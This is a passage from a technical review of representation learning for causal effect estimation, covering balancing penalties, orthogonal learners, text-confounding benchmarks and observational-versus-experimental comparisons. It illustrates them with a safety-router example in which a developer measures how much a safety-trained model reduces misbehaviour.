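Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, give conditions for a representation to be valid. Write τ_Φ(φ) for the average effect among all prompts with the representation φ. Φ is valid if two equalities hold:

1. τ(x) = τ_Φ(Φ(x))
2. τ_Φ(φ) = E(Y | A = 1, Φ(X) = φ) − E(Y | A = 0, Φ(X) = φ)

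If the first condition fails, the representation groups together prompts on which the intervention has different effects, so it loses **heterogeneity**. If the second fails, comparing the two models' grades within a group no longer gives that group's average effect. This is **representation-induced confounding bias**, and a larger log does not remove it.

The blurred flag causes both problems:

| Group | True average effect (points) | Difference in the log (points) |
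|---|---|---|
| Marked | −2.41 | +0.34 |
| Unmarked | −0.20 | +0.55 |

The true effects are −3 for sensitive prompts and −0.05 for ordinary ones. Grouping by the blurred flag changes these to −2.41 and −0.20. These effects are less specific, but their average is still −0.64, so the wrong sign comes entirely from the confounding bias.

If a coin flip had assigned the prompts, the differences in the log would match the true group effects. *Representation Learning for Sample-Efficient CATE Estimation by Leveraging Multiple Outcomes* (2026) studies this case, where the data are experimental. An imperfect representation then loses only detail, because it still gives the average of the conditional effects within each group.

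What a representation can safely drop depends on what each feature influences. Melnychuk and colleagues distinguish four types:

| Feature influences | Example | Result of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither assignment nor grade | A stray double space | None |
| Assignment only | Account region in a staged rollout, if it has no bearing on the grade | None |
| Grade only | Odd phrasing that the router doesn't read | Less specific effects |
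| Both | Sensitivity | Less specific effects and confounding bias |

Some summaries of the confounders are still enough for valid adjustment. The pair of correct outcome predictions, Q₁(X) and Q₀(X), is one, even though it discards most details of the confounders. Using the propensity score alone doesn't introduce confounding either, but it loses information about how the effect varies with X.

Clivio, Feller and Holmes (2024), in *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference*, derive a formula for the size of the bias. Let w(X) be how common a prompt is in all traffic relative to its frequency in one model's log, and w(Φ) the same ratio for its representation. The bias in that model's estimated misbehaviour rate is the average, over the prompts in its log, of

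[ rate given Φ − rate given X ] × [ w(X) − w(Φ) ]

The first bracket is zero if the lost details don't help to predict the grade, and the second is zero if they don't help to predict the assignment. Bias therefore arises only if the lost details help to predict both. With the blurred flag, the formula gives −0.66 points for the baseline and +0.49 for the safety-trained model. The difference between these, 1.15 points, is the whole gap between −0.64 and +0.51.

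Researchers in domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another, knew of the problem before 2023. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) examined an objective of the same form as CFR's. Theorists can rule out the loss of information by assuming that Φ is invertible, as *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* still does for its error bound. But few of the methods that Melnychuk and colleagues reviewed enforce invertibility during training.

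### Bounds on the bias

An analyst can measure how much information about the assignment Φ has lost, because X is still in the log. Melnychuk and colleagues use this to calculate a range for each group's effect. Their method works on top of any trained representation:

1. Estimate the propensity score twice, once from X and once from Φ(X).
2. For each value φ, find Γ(φ), the largest factor by which the odds of assignment given X differ from the odds given φ, in either direction.
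3. Estimate the distribution of outcomes for each model given φ.
4. Calculate the smallest and largest effects compatible with Γ(φ) and those distributions.

The last step uses the marginal sensitivity model, in which Λ limits the strength of an unlogged confounder. An analyst has to guess Λ but can estimate Γ(φ) from the log. If the router recorded its probabilities, the analyst knows one of the two propensity scores exactly.

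With the blurred flag, a marked prompt has odds of 2.85 to 1 of reaching the safety-trained model. The true odds are 9 to 1 for a sensitive prompt and 1 to 9 for an ordinary one, so Γ is about 26 for marked prompts and about 55 for unmarked ones. The resulting range for the average effect is −6.7 to +28.5 points. This range contains the true value and correctly shows that the blurred flag can't determine the sign of the effect, but it provides little other information.

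The bounds are deliberately cautious. Γ also rises when Φ drops a feature that influences only the assignment, even though dropping it causes no bias. The bounds are most useful for checking effects on particular groups. For the average effect, an analyst with a good estimate of e(X) can put it into a doubly robust estimator and get a single number.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested the bounds by using them to decide whom to treat, leaving a case undecided if its bounds included zero. On HC-MNIST, a simulated problem whose covariates are images of handwritten digits, CFR with a Wasserstein penalty chose wrongly in 31.2% of cases. Using the bounds cut the error rate by 11.5 percentage points among the cases still decided. But TARNet, which has no such penalty, decided every case with an error rate of 11.0%.

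### Stretching and shrinking

The three flags show that a balanced representation can fail, but not when a trained network will produce one that does. In *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2026) analyse how each part of the objective changes distances between prompts.

Fitting the outcomes tends to stretch the representation. Two prompts may differ by a few words but have very different misbehaviour rates. A head that changes only gradually can predict both rates if Φ places the prompts far apart. The steepest slope of the whole network is at most the steepest slope of Φ times that of the head, so if the head is less steep than the true outcome function, Φ must stretch some distances for the network to fit that function.

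The balancing penalty has the opposite effect. Multiplying every value of Φ by 0.5 halves the Wasserstein distance between the groups, so a network trained only on the penalty shrinks distances. The two effects conflict wherever the groups are far apart and the outcomes also vary. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that balancing works well only if the outcomes or effects vary little in regions with poor overlap, which they call the "low overlap – low heterogeneity" assumption.

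Their proof is less specific than this conclusion. It works by shrinking the whole representation at once, and the normalisation of Φ in Shalit and colleagues' method should largely prevent that. It doesn't show that a network trained on the full objective will shrink the regions of poor overlap in particular. That is an interpretation, though a reasonable one, because moving those regions closer together reduces the distance most.

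The assumption holds when the features that separate the groups don't affect the grade, as in a rollout by region where users in both regions ask similar things.

Judging from how routers work rather than from experiments, a safety router probably tends to produce the opposite case. The better the router works, the fewer risky prompts the baseline answers, and those are the prompts on which the models' misbehaviour rates differ most. In the version of the example where the router sends 99% of sensitive prompts and 20% of ordinary ones to the safety-trained model, sensitive prompts have much worse overlap and account for 94% of the average effect. A penalty that pulls sensitive prompts towards ordinary ones therefore hides most of the effect the developer wants to measure.

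### Experiments with and without the penalty

The 2023 paper reports errors in the estimated conditional effect on the infant health data (IHDP) and HC-MNIST. In HC-MNIST, the outcomes depend on an image's brightness, its digit and one extra yes/no variable, and they vary widely whether overlap is good or poor. The table gives these errors as root PEHE on held-out data, with 10-dimensional representations for IHDP and 78-dimensional ones for HC-MNIST.

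| Method | IHDP | HC-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| TARNet (no penalty) | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| CFR, MMD, α = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| CFR, MMD, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| CFR, Wasserstein, α = 1 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| CFR, Wasserstein, α = 2 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Causal forest | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| True conditional effects | 0.42 | 0.51 |

(The true effects don't score zero because the comparison uses simulated outcomes that include noise.)

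Balancing helped on IHDP and hurt on HC-MNIST, as expected from the assumption. Melnychuk and colleagues consider the assumption partly true on IHDP, because overlap is poor and one of the two outcome functions is linear. On HC-MNIST, a mild MMD penalty did little harm, but the Wasserstein penalty nearly doubled the error and left CFR much less accurate than a causal forest, which uses no neural network. Two datasets can't establish a general rule, and these two differ in size and dimension as well as in overlap.

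The 2026 paper adds 77 datasets from the 2016 ACIC competition. Each combines the 82 covariates of a real study of developmental disorders with simulated treatments and outcomes. Applying an orthogonal learner, a second-stage correction described below, to ten kinds of balanced network reduced the error in 60.3% to 80.5% of runs, depending on the network, the correction and the quantity estimated.

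These results are stronger evidence that the correction helps than that the penalty harms. For the conditional effect, the correction improved balanced networks in 64–78% of runs, but it also improved plain TARNet in 67–69%. If the penalty caused most of the harm, one would expect a bigger gap. On HC-MNIST, the correction reduced CFR's error by 0.016–0.035 with α at 0.1, and TARNet's by 0.014–0.017.

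In a small simulation with two covariates, where the outcomes vary everywhere, balancing increased the error even with invertible networks. On IHDP, balanced invertible networks beat the orthogonal learners at some values of α, but the best α for predicting outcomes differed from the best for estimating effects.

### Balancing over time

In conversations, as in medical histories, earlier events influence later assignments. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, took two networks built for such data and retrained them without their balancing parts. One was the Causal Transformer, proposed earlier by Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel.

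In simulations of tumour growth, a parameter γ sets how strongly a patient's history determines treatment. At γ = 1, balancing made almost no difference. At γ = 10, the Causal Transformer's error one step ahead was 5.7 with balancing and 4.4 without, and its error five steps ahead was 7.5 with balancing and 5.1 without. The balanced version's results also varied more between runs. For the other network, CRN, balancing at γ = 10 slightly increased the error one step ahead and slightly reduced it five steps ahead.

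Huang and colleagues then trained a decoder to reconstruct the patients' covariates from each representation. At γ = 10, the decoder's error kept falling for the unbalanced Causal Transformer but never stabilized for the balanced one, which suggests that balancing had removed a lot of the original information. Plots of the representations showed the treatment groups about as far apart as before, so removing this information had done little to balance them.

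The same paper contains evidence in favour of balancing. Among networks that ignore the order of events, CFR had a lower error than TARNet (2.4 against 2.8) when assignment was strongly biased (γ = 10). But both did worse than a pair of ordinary linear regressions, one per treatment (about 1.0), and worse than drawing a random outcome from the patient's history (1.8), so neither network was much use in that setting.

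### The case for balancing

The main argument for balancing is that a flexible network may fit chance patterns in features that don't affect the grade, and suppressing those features reduces variance. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) describes the goal as removing the signal that reveals the treatment while keeping what predicts outcomes. But a confounder such as sensitivity both reveals the treatment and predicts the outcome, so no representation can satisfy both aims.

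The amount of bias worth accepting depends on the size of the log. In the routing example, replacing the exact flag with the blurred one reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.08 points but adds 1.15 points of bias. Under the usual formulas, the blurred flag would have the lower mean squared error only in a log of fewer than about 360 prompts. A medical study may well be that small, but a deployed model's log won't be. Accepting the bias would be easier to justify if the representation also removed hundreds of irrelevant features. Rare outcomes also make even a large log less informative than its row count suggests.

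Other researchers try to balance more gently. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) proposes a stochastic version of the MMD penalty. In tumour simulations, a decoder reconstructed the covariates more accurately from representations trained with this penalty than from those trained with three other balancing objectives. The new penalty helped most at long horizons and under strong confounding, and made little difference when confounding was weak.

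*Deep Disentangled Representation Network for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) instead tries to separate confounders from features that influence only the assignment or only the outcome, arguing that balancing them together increases both bias and variance. It acknowledges that telling them apart precisely is difficult. This is easier for a developer, because a feature can't be a confounder if the router reads neither it nor anything correlated with it.

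### Invertible networks and reconstruction

An invertible Φ can't lose a confounder. Normalising flows, which are networks made of reversible steps, are invertible by design. But their output must have as many dimensions as their input, so the analyst loses the benefit of a compact representation. They also train more slowly, taking about 85 milliseconds per step in the 2026 experiments, compared with 9 for TARNet.

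The balancing penalty can also shrink an important feature even when the representation is invertible. The feature is still recoverable in principle, but the head needs a steeper slope to use it, and the standard penalty on complicated heads discourages steep slopes.

A reconstruction loss like DKLITE's is a softer version of the same idea. In the 2023 paper's two-covariate simulation, adding this loss to TARNet reduced the error from 0.55–0.59 to 0.50–0.53 when Φ had two dimensions. It hardly helped when Φ had one dimension, since a network can't easily store two numbers in one. It did not help on HC-MNIST. With prompts, a decoder could also score well by recovering topic and length while missing a short phrase that decided the routing.

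### Orthogonal learners

A more promising remedy is to use the representation to describe the effect, but not to adjust for confounding. Orthogonal learners do this in three steps:

1. Train a representation network such as TARNet to get Φ(X).
2. Estimate Q₁, Q₀ and e from the full X.
3. Calculate a corrected effect ψᵢ for each prompt and fit a model that predicts it from Φ(Xᵢ).

In the version called the DR-learner, ψᵢ is the predicted effect for prompt i plus a weighted correction for the prediction error. This sum is prompt i's term in the doubly robust estimator.

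"Orthogonal" means that small errors in Q and e have almost no effect on the target of the final fit. The remaining effect depends on the product of the two errors, so halving both reduces it to a quarter.

When Φ is the blurred flag, ψᵢ averages −2.41 among marked prompts and −0.20 among unmarked ones, which are the true effects for those groups. When Φ is constant, ψᵢ averages −0.64 overall. The poor representation still hides the difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts, but it no longer biases the average.

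The choice of learner matters when overlap is poor. Two alternatives to the DR-learner, the R-learner and the IVW-learner, give less weight to prompts that almost always go to one model. With a constant Φ, they estimate the overlap-weighted effect, which is only −0.09 points under the 99% router. The DR-learner keeps the original population but can give individual responses very large weights. To stabilise it, Melnychuk and colleagues' implementation drops the correction for responses with an estimated propensity below 0.05. Under the 99% router, this would remove the correction for every sensitive prompt that the baseline answered, so the estimate for those prompts would depend entirely on Q₀.

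Feeding Φ(X) rather than X into the last step seems to matter. On the ACIC datasets, learners that predicted the conditional effect from the raw covariates with a similar small network beat TARNet in only 7–19% of runs. The correction doesn't always help. On IHDP, where some propensities are extreme, the three orthogonal learners had errors between 0.523 and 0.563, compared with 0.518 for plain TARNet.

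Two other proposals also address weak overlap. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) looks for representations that lose no confounding information, of which the propensity and prognostic scores are special cases. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the features and regularises the effect model more heavily where overlap is poor. This improved estimates in the paper's simulations, but under a safety router it would simplify the estimated effect most on the risky prompts.

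If the router logged its probabilities, a simpler safeguard is to pass e(X) directly to both heads alongside Φ(X) and leave it out of the balancing penalty. By Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem, adjusting for any set of features that includes the propensity score is enough to remove the confounding. Any information Φ loses may then make the conditional effects less specific, but it can't bring the bias back. In the routing example, e(X) is either 0.9 or 0.1, so it identifies the flag exactly.

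## Tests on data whose true effect is known

Infant health records and handwritten digits are poor substitutes for prompts, so several groups have run semi-synthetic tests that use real texts but simulate the treatment assignment and the outcome. They then check whether a method recovers the effect built into the simulation. Other researchers have used logs from online platforms, where the confounding was not simulated, and compared their estimates with the results of randomised experiments on the same platforms.

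### Newsgroup posts and European laws

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, used 18,331 posts from old internet discussion groups (a collection called 20 Newsgroups) and 62,007 European Union legal texts. In their simplest setting, the confounder U is 1 if a post is about computers and 0 otherwise. A computer post has an 88% chance of treatment, and any other post has a 50% chance. The simulated outcome is

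Y = 2A + 0.5U + noise

The true effect is therefore 2 for every post, and overlap on the confounder is good. The methods are given the text, the treatment and the outcome, but not U. In other settings the confounder is religion, a three-way split (computers, religion or everything else), or, for the EU texts, five labels such as trade and agriculture that can occur together.

Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of turning a text into features. The first is an embedding from an OpenAI model. The second is a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. The third is a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each embedding into 128 features, at most 32 of them non-zero for any one text. As an optional step, they selected a subset of the sparse features by adding those that predict the treatment until a test on held-out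 texts showed that the rest did not improve the prediction.

They then estimated the effect with double machine learning (DML) and with coarsened exact matching. DML is a form of doubly robust estimation that fits the outcome and propensity models on one part of the data and applies them to another. Coarsened exact matching sorts each feature into a few bins and compares treated with untreated texts only if they fall in the same bin for every feature.

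The table gives the average bias over 100 simulations. For matching, the brackets show the share of treated texts that found a match.

| Features and estimator | Computers | Religion | Three classes | Five EU labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.286 |
| Embeddings, DML | 0.187 | 0.120 | 0.191 | 0.291 |
| Sparse features, DML | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
| Topics, matching | 0.115 (2%) | 0.047 (2%) | 0.104 (2%) | 0.034 (21%) |
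| Sparse features, matching | 0.036 (0.3%) | 0.006 (0.4%) | 0.021 (0.3%) | 0.034 (0.3%) |
| Selected sparse features, matching | 0.031 (15%) | 0.039 (82%) | 0.027 (5%) | 0.031 (0.4%) |

Adjusting for the embeddings was worse than not adjusting at all, in every setting. With the same estimator, adjusting for the sparse features removed about two thirds of the bias on the newsgroup posts. The autoencoder computes these features from the embeddings, so the embeddings can't lack any information that the features contain. Zhong and colleagues suspect that simple prediction models learn the topic more easily from sparse features, and that careful tuning might close the gap.

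DML's 95% confidence intervals were tight but missed the true effect in all 100 simulations of every setting, whichever features it used. An analyst with a real log, where the true effect is unknown, could not have told from the interval that the estimate was wrong.

Matching had much less bias, but it discarded most of the data. With all 128 sparse features, it kept only a few dozen of the treated newsgroup posts. Discarding the rest did no harm because the effect was 2 for every post. In the routing example, where the effect differs between prompts, discarding data would change the estimate, as trimming does. A few dozen texts also provide much less information about a rare outcome than about a continuous one. The safety-trained model's responses to forty sensitive prompts would include, on average, less than one case of misbehaviour.

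Zhong and colleagues call the results on the EU texts mixed. Matching on sparse features had low bias, and its intervals contained the true effect in over 90% of simulations, but it kept less than 1% of the treated texts. The topic model had about the same bias and kept 21%, but its intervals contained the true effect in only 59% of simulations. DML left nearly half of the original bias with either kind of feature. Every text had a reasonable chance of being treated or untreated, but some combinations of labels were so rare that the data had too few treated or too few control texts with those labels. The outcome model also failed to converge. Real prompts probably resemble this setting more than the simpler ones, since one prompt can be medical, emotional and in French at once.

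The comparison with topic models depends heavily on where the matching splits each feature's positive values. Zhong and colleagues split them at the median. When they moved the split to the 80th percentile, the topic model's bias fell from 0.115 to 0.041 in the computer setting and from 0.104 to 0.026 with three classes, while the results for sparse features hardly changed. The topic model's poor results on the newsgroup posts were therefore partly due to the choice of split.

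These tests are easier than a deployment log partly because their confounding is mild. In the computer setting, the bias before adjustment is less than 8% of the true effect, but in the routing example it is 1.81 points, nearly three times the true effect. The best method for computer posts removed about 80% of the bias. If it did the same in the routing example, the estimated benefit would be 0.27 points instead of 0.64.

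The simulations also include no variable that affects only the treatment assignment. Selecting features because they predict the treatment is safe when only the confounder predicts it. In a staged rollout, the same procedure would also keep every feature that reflects the user's region, which the adjustment may not need.

Sparse features have the advantage that people can interpret them. Zhong and colleagues had a language model describe the posts that activate each feature. In the religion setting, the procedure selected a feature for Bible citations in all 100 simulations, as hoped. A developer could likewise check whether the selected features correspond to the information the router uses. Another warning sign is the selection of nearly all the features. This happened in the three-class and EU settings with an autoencoder of only 32 features, which suggests that the autoencoder was too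 small to represent the confounders separately.

### Confounding in a few words or in the whole text

Zhang and Cai simulated treatments and outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Both the treatment and the outcome depended on whether a physician's note from the first eight hours after admission mentioned shock or low blood pressure, and on whether it mentioned infection, sepsis or pneumonia.

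The CATR method gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a weight and predicts the treatment and outcome from the weighted text. One penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and another applies if the errors in predicting the treatment are related to the errors in predicting the outcome. If the selected words contain all the confounding information, these errors should be independent. A relationship between them therefore shows that some of that information is missing, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the information is complete.

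This check assumes that the outcome's random noise doesn't depend on the text or the treatment. A yes/no grade violates this assumption, because the grade varies more when a response has a 5% chance of being bad than when it has a 0.1% chance. Zhang and Cai acknowledge that discrete outcomes may need more flexible assumptions.

Over 200 simulations, 11% of the notes had propensity scores outside the range 0.03 to 0.97 with CATR, compared with 31% with CausalBERT, a language model trained to predict both treatment and outcome from the full text. The doubly robust estimate had an average error of 0.26 with CATR and 0.35 with CausalBERT, and both methods' intervals contained the true effect in roughly 90% of simulations.

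Zhang and Cai also ran TARNet and CFR on the notes, which gives a direct test of the balancing penalty on text. The penalty made almost no difference to the estimate of the average effect, whose average error was 0.145 without the penalty and 0.143 with it.

Both errors are lower than CATR's 0.26. But the networks' intervals contained the true effect only about a fifth of the time, because their estimates varied between simulations about eight times as much as their standard errors implied. Zhang and Cai therefore set aside estimates from outcome regression alone, including CATR's own, as overconfident. That is sensible for an analyst who needs to know whether an effect is real, but the simpler networks still came closer to the truth on average.

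In another simulation, the effect varied between patients. The researchers found a direction in the embedding space that predicts a patient's organ-failure score, and used each note's position along it as the confounder. The chance of treatment and the size of the effect rose with this confounder. The table shows the error in the conditional effects (root PEHE) as the researchers reduced overlap.

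| Overlap | TARNet | CFR | CATR | True average effect for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Poor | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Balancing did not protect against poor overlap, the problem it is meant to solve. When overlap was poor, both networks did worse than a method that ignores the text and predicts the true average for every patient. This isn't a decisive test of the penalty, however, because Zhang and Cai's main comparison used the original authors' code or reported settings where they could, and a penalty weight that suits 25 columns of infant health data may not suit clinical notes.

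Token selection can increase error when the confounder is spread over the whole text. Zhang and Cai compared CATR with a version that keeps the whole text, varying where in the note the confounding lay. When 43 words determined the confounder, selection reduced the error of the doubly robust estimate from 0.28 to 0.23. When the confounder lay in one passage, about 14% of the note on average, selection reduced that error from 0.42 to 0.30. When the confounder was spread over the whole note, selection raised the doubly robust error from 0.37 to 0.39 and the error of inverse propensity weighting from 0.13 to 0.29.

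A router that checks conversations for a list of risky terms resembles the 43-word case. A router that scores the mood of the whole conversation is closer to the whole-note case, where dropping words discards some of the information that determined the assignment. The developer knows which kind of router it uses and can choose a method to match.

### Embeddings and the models fitted to them

The poor results for embeddings in the newsgroup test contrast with those in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025), which used 50,000 film reviews, each represented by 768 numbers from the language model BERT. Each review's sentiment influenced both a simulated treatment and its outcome. DML was unbiased with plain linear models but clearly biased with lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, and with random forests, which average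 many decision trees. Methods that relied on an outcome model alone were biased whichever model they used. The results come from only five simulations, but the same pattern appeared with chest X-rays.

A pretrained network's features have no natural axes. If we rotate the list of numbers that one layer produces and adjust the next layer's weights to match, the network's output stays the same. If one of the layer's 768 numbers encoded sentiment, a random rotation would spread that information across all 768.

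Lasso assumes only a few numbers matter, and a decision tree splits on one number at a time, so both have trouble with the rotated version. A plain linear model does equally well before and after the rotation.

For more complicated confounding, Schulte and colleagues turn to neural networks. They prove that DML gives valid intervals if the outcome and propensity functions consist of smooth pieces with few inputs each. If a piece has s derivatives and p inputs, the condition is

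(smallest s/p in the outcome function) × (smallest s/p in the propensity function) > 1/4

For example, the condition holds if every piece has fewer inputs than twice its number of derivatives. The number of inputs can be small because embeddings vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions. The researchers estimate that the 1,024 features of their X-rays vary in only about 12 directions. In a test with 500 X-rays, pretrained features gave unbiased estimates, while networks trained from scratch on the images did not. A developer with few cases of misbehaviour has a similar reason to start from a pretrained embedding.

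Dawoud and El-Shamy (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) also found that trees do badly on embeddings. They simulated 2,000 freelancers, with profile texts written from templates according to each person's ability, and set the true effect of a training course at $557 a month. The unadjusted comparison gave $1,156, and adjusting for structured data such as age and experience gave $866. Adding the text reduced the estimate to $690 with boosted trees and $615 with a neural network. Over ten runs, the average bias was 8% for the network and 17% and 23% for two tree methods, though the network's estimates varied more.

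Dawoud and El-Shamy report a bias of just −0.86% with an optimised network, but that figure deserves some scepticism. Their simulation has a second confounder, motivation, which doesn't affect the profile text. Unless motivation can be inferred from the structured data, even perfect adjustment for everything on record would leave some bias, so the estimate may be this close to the truth partly because errors cancel out. An analyst with a real log also doesn't know the true effect, and so can't tune a network by checking which version comes closest to it.

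All these tests presuppose that the embedding retains the confounder. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, works out when it does, for texts in which each word is an independent draw from a mixture of K topics. If we represent a document by the average of its word embeddings, the expected result is

μ = Cθ

where θ is the document's mixture of topics and column k of the matrix C is the average word embedding for topic k. If no two mixtures give the same μ, knowing μ is equivalent to knowing θ. Adjusting for the embedding is then valid exactly when adjusting for the topic mixture is.

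Three conditions must hold for this equivalence to be exact:

1. The document must be long enough for its average to be close to μ. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a 20-word prompt has about five times the error of a 500-word essay.
2. The embedding must have at least K − 1 dimensions, which modern embeddings almost certainly do.
3. Different topic mixtures must have different embeddings. For standard pretrained embeddings, this is an assumption.

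Freyaldenhoven presents a theory and some illustrations of the geometry, but doesn't test an estimated treatment effect. The theory doesn't cover embeddings from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, because these aren't averages of fixed word vectors. It also leaves out word order. "How do I stop my brother hurting himself" and "how do I stop myself hurting my brother" are almost the same mixture of topics, but a safety router might treat them differently.

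These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each group assumed a different part of the problem was solved. Freyaldenhoven asks whether the embedding preserves the confounder. Schulte and colleagues assume that it does, and ask which prediction models can find it. Zhang and Cai examine what happens when the text contains much besides the confounder. Zhong and colleagues' use of lasso doesn't contradict the warning against it, because they apply it to sparse features, which the autoencoder builds so that only a few are active at once.

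Zhong and colleagues' results still disagree with Schulte and colleagues' argument. Zhong and colleagues used a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model with a ridge penalty, which shrinks all coefficients a little. Neither model depends on how the axes are rotated, so by that argument both should have worked on embeddings. The two tests differ in their texts, embedding models and penalties, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. It is safest to try several combinations on data with a known effect before trusting any of them on a log.

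### Learning a router from a log

In the tests so far, the treatment is an invented label on a text. In *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025), the treatment is the choice of language model. Routing benchmarks often record every model's answer to every query, so researchers can hide all but one answer per query, choosing which to keep as a biased router would, and still know how the hidden answers would have scored.

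They aim to build a better router, not to estimate the effect. Each row of data holds a query's embedding, the model that answered, a quality score and a cost. The utility of an answer is its quality minus λ times its cost, where λ is the weight the user gives to cost. A router's regret is the average utility it loses by not picking the best model for each query.

The routing paper fills in the missing utilities with doubly robust estimates, which apply a weighted correction only to the prediction for the model that answered. It reports that ignoring assignment bias makes the estimates inaccurate and the routing much worse. This result supports adjustment, and it comes from data that closely resemble a developer's log. But low regret doesn't prove that the estimated effects are accurate. In the routing example, a method that estimated the effect on sensitive prompts as −0.3 points would make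 the same choice as one that estimated it as −3, because the choice depends only on the sign.

Tsiourvas and colleagues propose two ways to train the router. One of them, which would fail on rare misbehaviour, labels each query with the model that has the best estimated outcome, then trains a classifier on these labels.

Suppose cost doesn't matter and the baseline gives an acceptable answer to an ordinary prompt. Its estimated misbehaviour rate for that prompt is the predicted 0.1% minus 0.1%/0.9, which comes to about −0.01%. The safety-trained model didn't answer, so its estimate stays at the predicted 0.05%. The baseline is therefore labelled as better, although it is actually worse. Every acceptable answer produces a label that favours the model that gave it, and over 99% of answers are acceptable, so the classifier would mostly learn to copy the old router.

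The other method puts the estimates themselves into the training objective, each weighted by the router's probability of choosing that model. The errors for similar prompts can then average out.

### A test on the developer's own log

None of these datasets has an outcome as rare as misbehaviour. A developer can build a closer test from only the prompts that the baseline answered, by pretending that the router sent some of them to another model. The baseline answered them all, so the true effect is zero.

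In the routing example, suppose the developer marks a random 90% of the baseline's 2,000 sensitive prompts and 10% of its 72,000 ordinary ones as "treated". The misbehaviour rate is then 1.08% in the treated group and 0.12% in the other, a false effect of 0.96 points. Adjusting for the exact sensitivity flag would bring the estimate to zero, with a standard error of about 0.06 points. The developer can then measure how much worse an embedding or a balanced representation does.

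The developer can also check whether the balancing penalty helps by repeating the test for several values of α and comparing the errors. A method that wrongly pulls every estimate towards zero would still pass the test, so the developer should also add a known effect by relabelling some of the grades. Another limitation is that the baseline's sensitive prompts may be milder than the rest.

The most important limit is that the simulated assignment depends only on features that the developer has logged. Published simulations have much the same limit. They usually use a confounder that is present in the text, so the results show only whether a method can find and adjust for it. Testing whether a real log would contain the confounder requires an assignment process that the researchers didn't design.

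### Comparisons with randomised experiments

Researchers can test an observational method against a randomised experiment if the organisation that ran the experiment also has non-randomised data on the same treatment. They estimate the effect from the non-randomised data and compare it with the experimental result. Any gap may come from a poor method or from a confounder that nobody logged.

In medicine, observational studies and randomised trials have often agreed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* cites an article that compared observational studies from 1985 to 1998 with randomised trials and found little evidence that the observational estimates were consistently larger or qualitatively different.

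Observational methods have a worse record in online advertising, even though the logs are far larger. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a re-analysis of 15 Facebook experiments covering 500 million users and 1.6 billion ads, in which observational methods could not recover the true effects accurately or consistently. These 15 experiments may have been unusually hard cases, and the re-analysis used traditional methods.

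Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) answered both doubts in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, chosen to be representative of large US ad experiments on Facebook. The median experiment ran for 30 days and had about 7.3 million users.

Each experiment randomly assigned people to a test group, who could see the ad, or a control group, who could not. Only 77% of the test group saw it. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to.

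The data included more than 5,000 features per user, such as age, number of friends, interests, recent activity with the advertiser, and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. The researchers used double machine learning (DML) and a form of propensity score matching, both with deep neural networks. The table shows the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the ad increased the outcome.

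| Outcome | Randomised experiment | DML | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

DML did much better than matching, but its median estimate was still about three times the experimental figure for the early and middle steps and nearly five times for the final ones. Relative errors were largest for the smallest true effects. This is a concern for safety work, where a developer may want to know whether a small training change reduced misbehaviour by 5%.

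Gordon and colleagues believe that the cause is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Whether a user sees an ad depends on a real-time auction, and Facebook doesn't normally keep the details of each auction, so the logged features describe the user well but omit much of what determined whether the ad was shown. To reconstruct the assignment, analysts would need to know the chances that the ad entered the auction, that it won, and that it then appeared on the screen.

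The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when there were more users, when fewer of them saw the ad, and when the propensity model predicted exposure better. A larger pool of unexposed users makes it easier to find good comparisons for the exposed ones. The safety router in the running example leaves only a small comparison pool for sensitive prompts, since only a tenth of them reach the baseline.

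Another Facebook comparison had a much better result. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied how people influence their friends by sharing information and media. They had a randomised experiment with 220 million observations and a non-randomised comparison group with 677 million.

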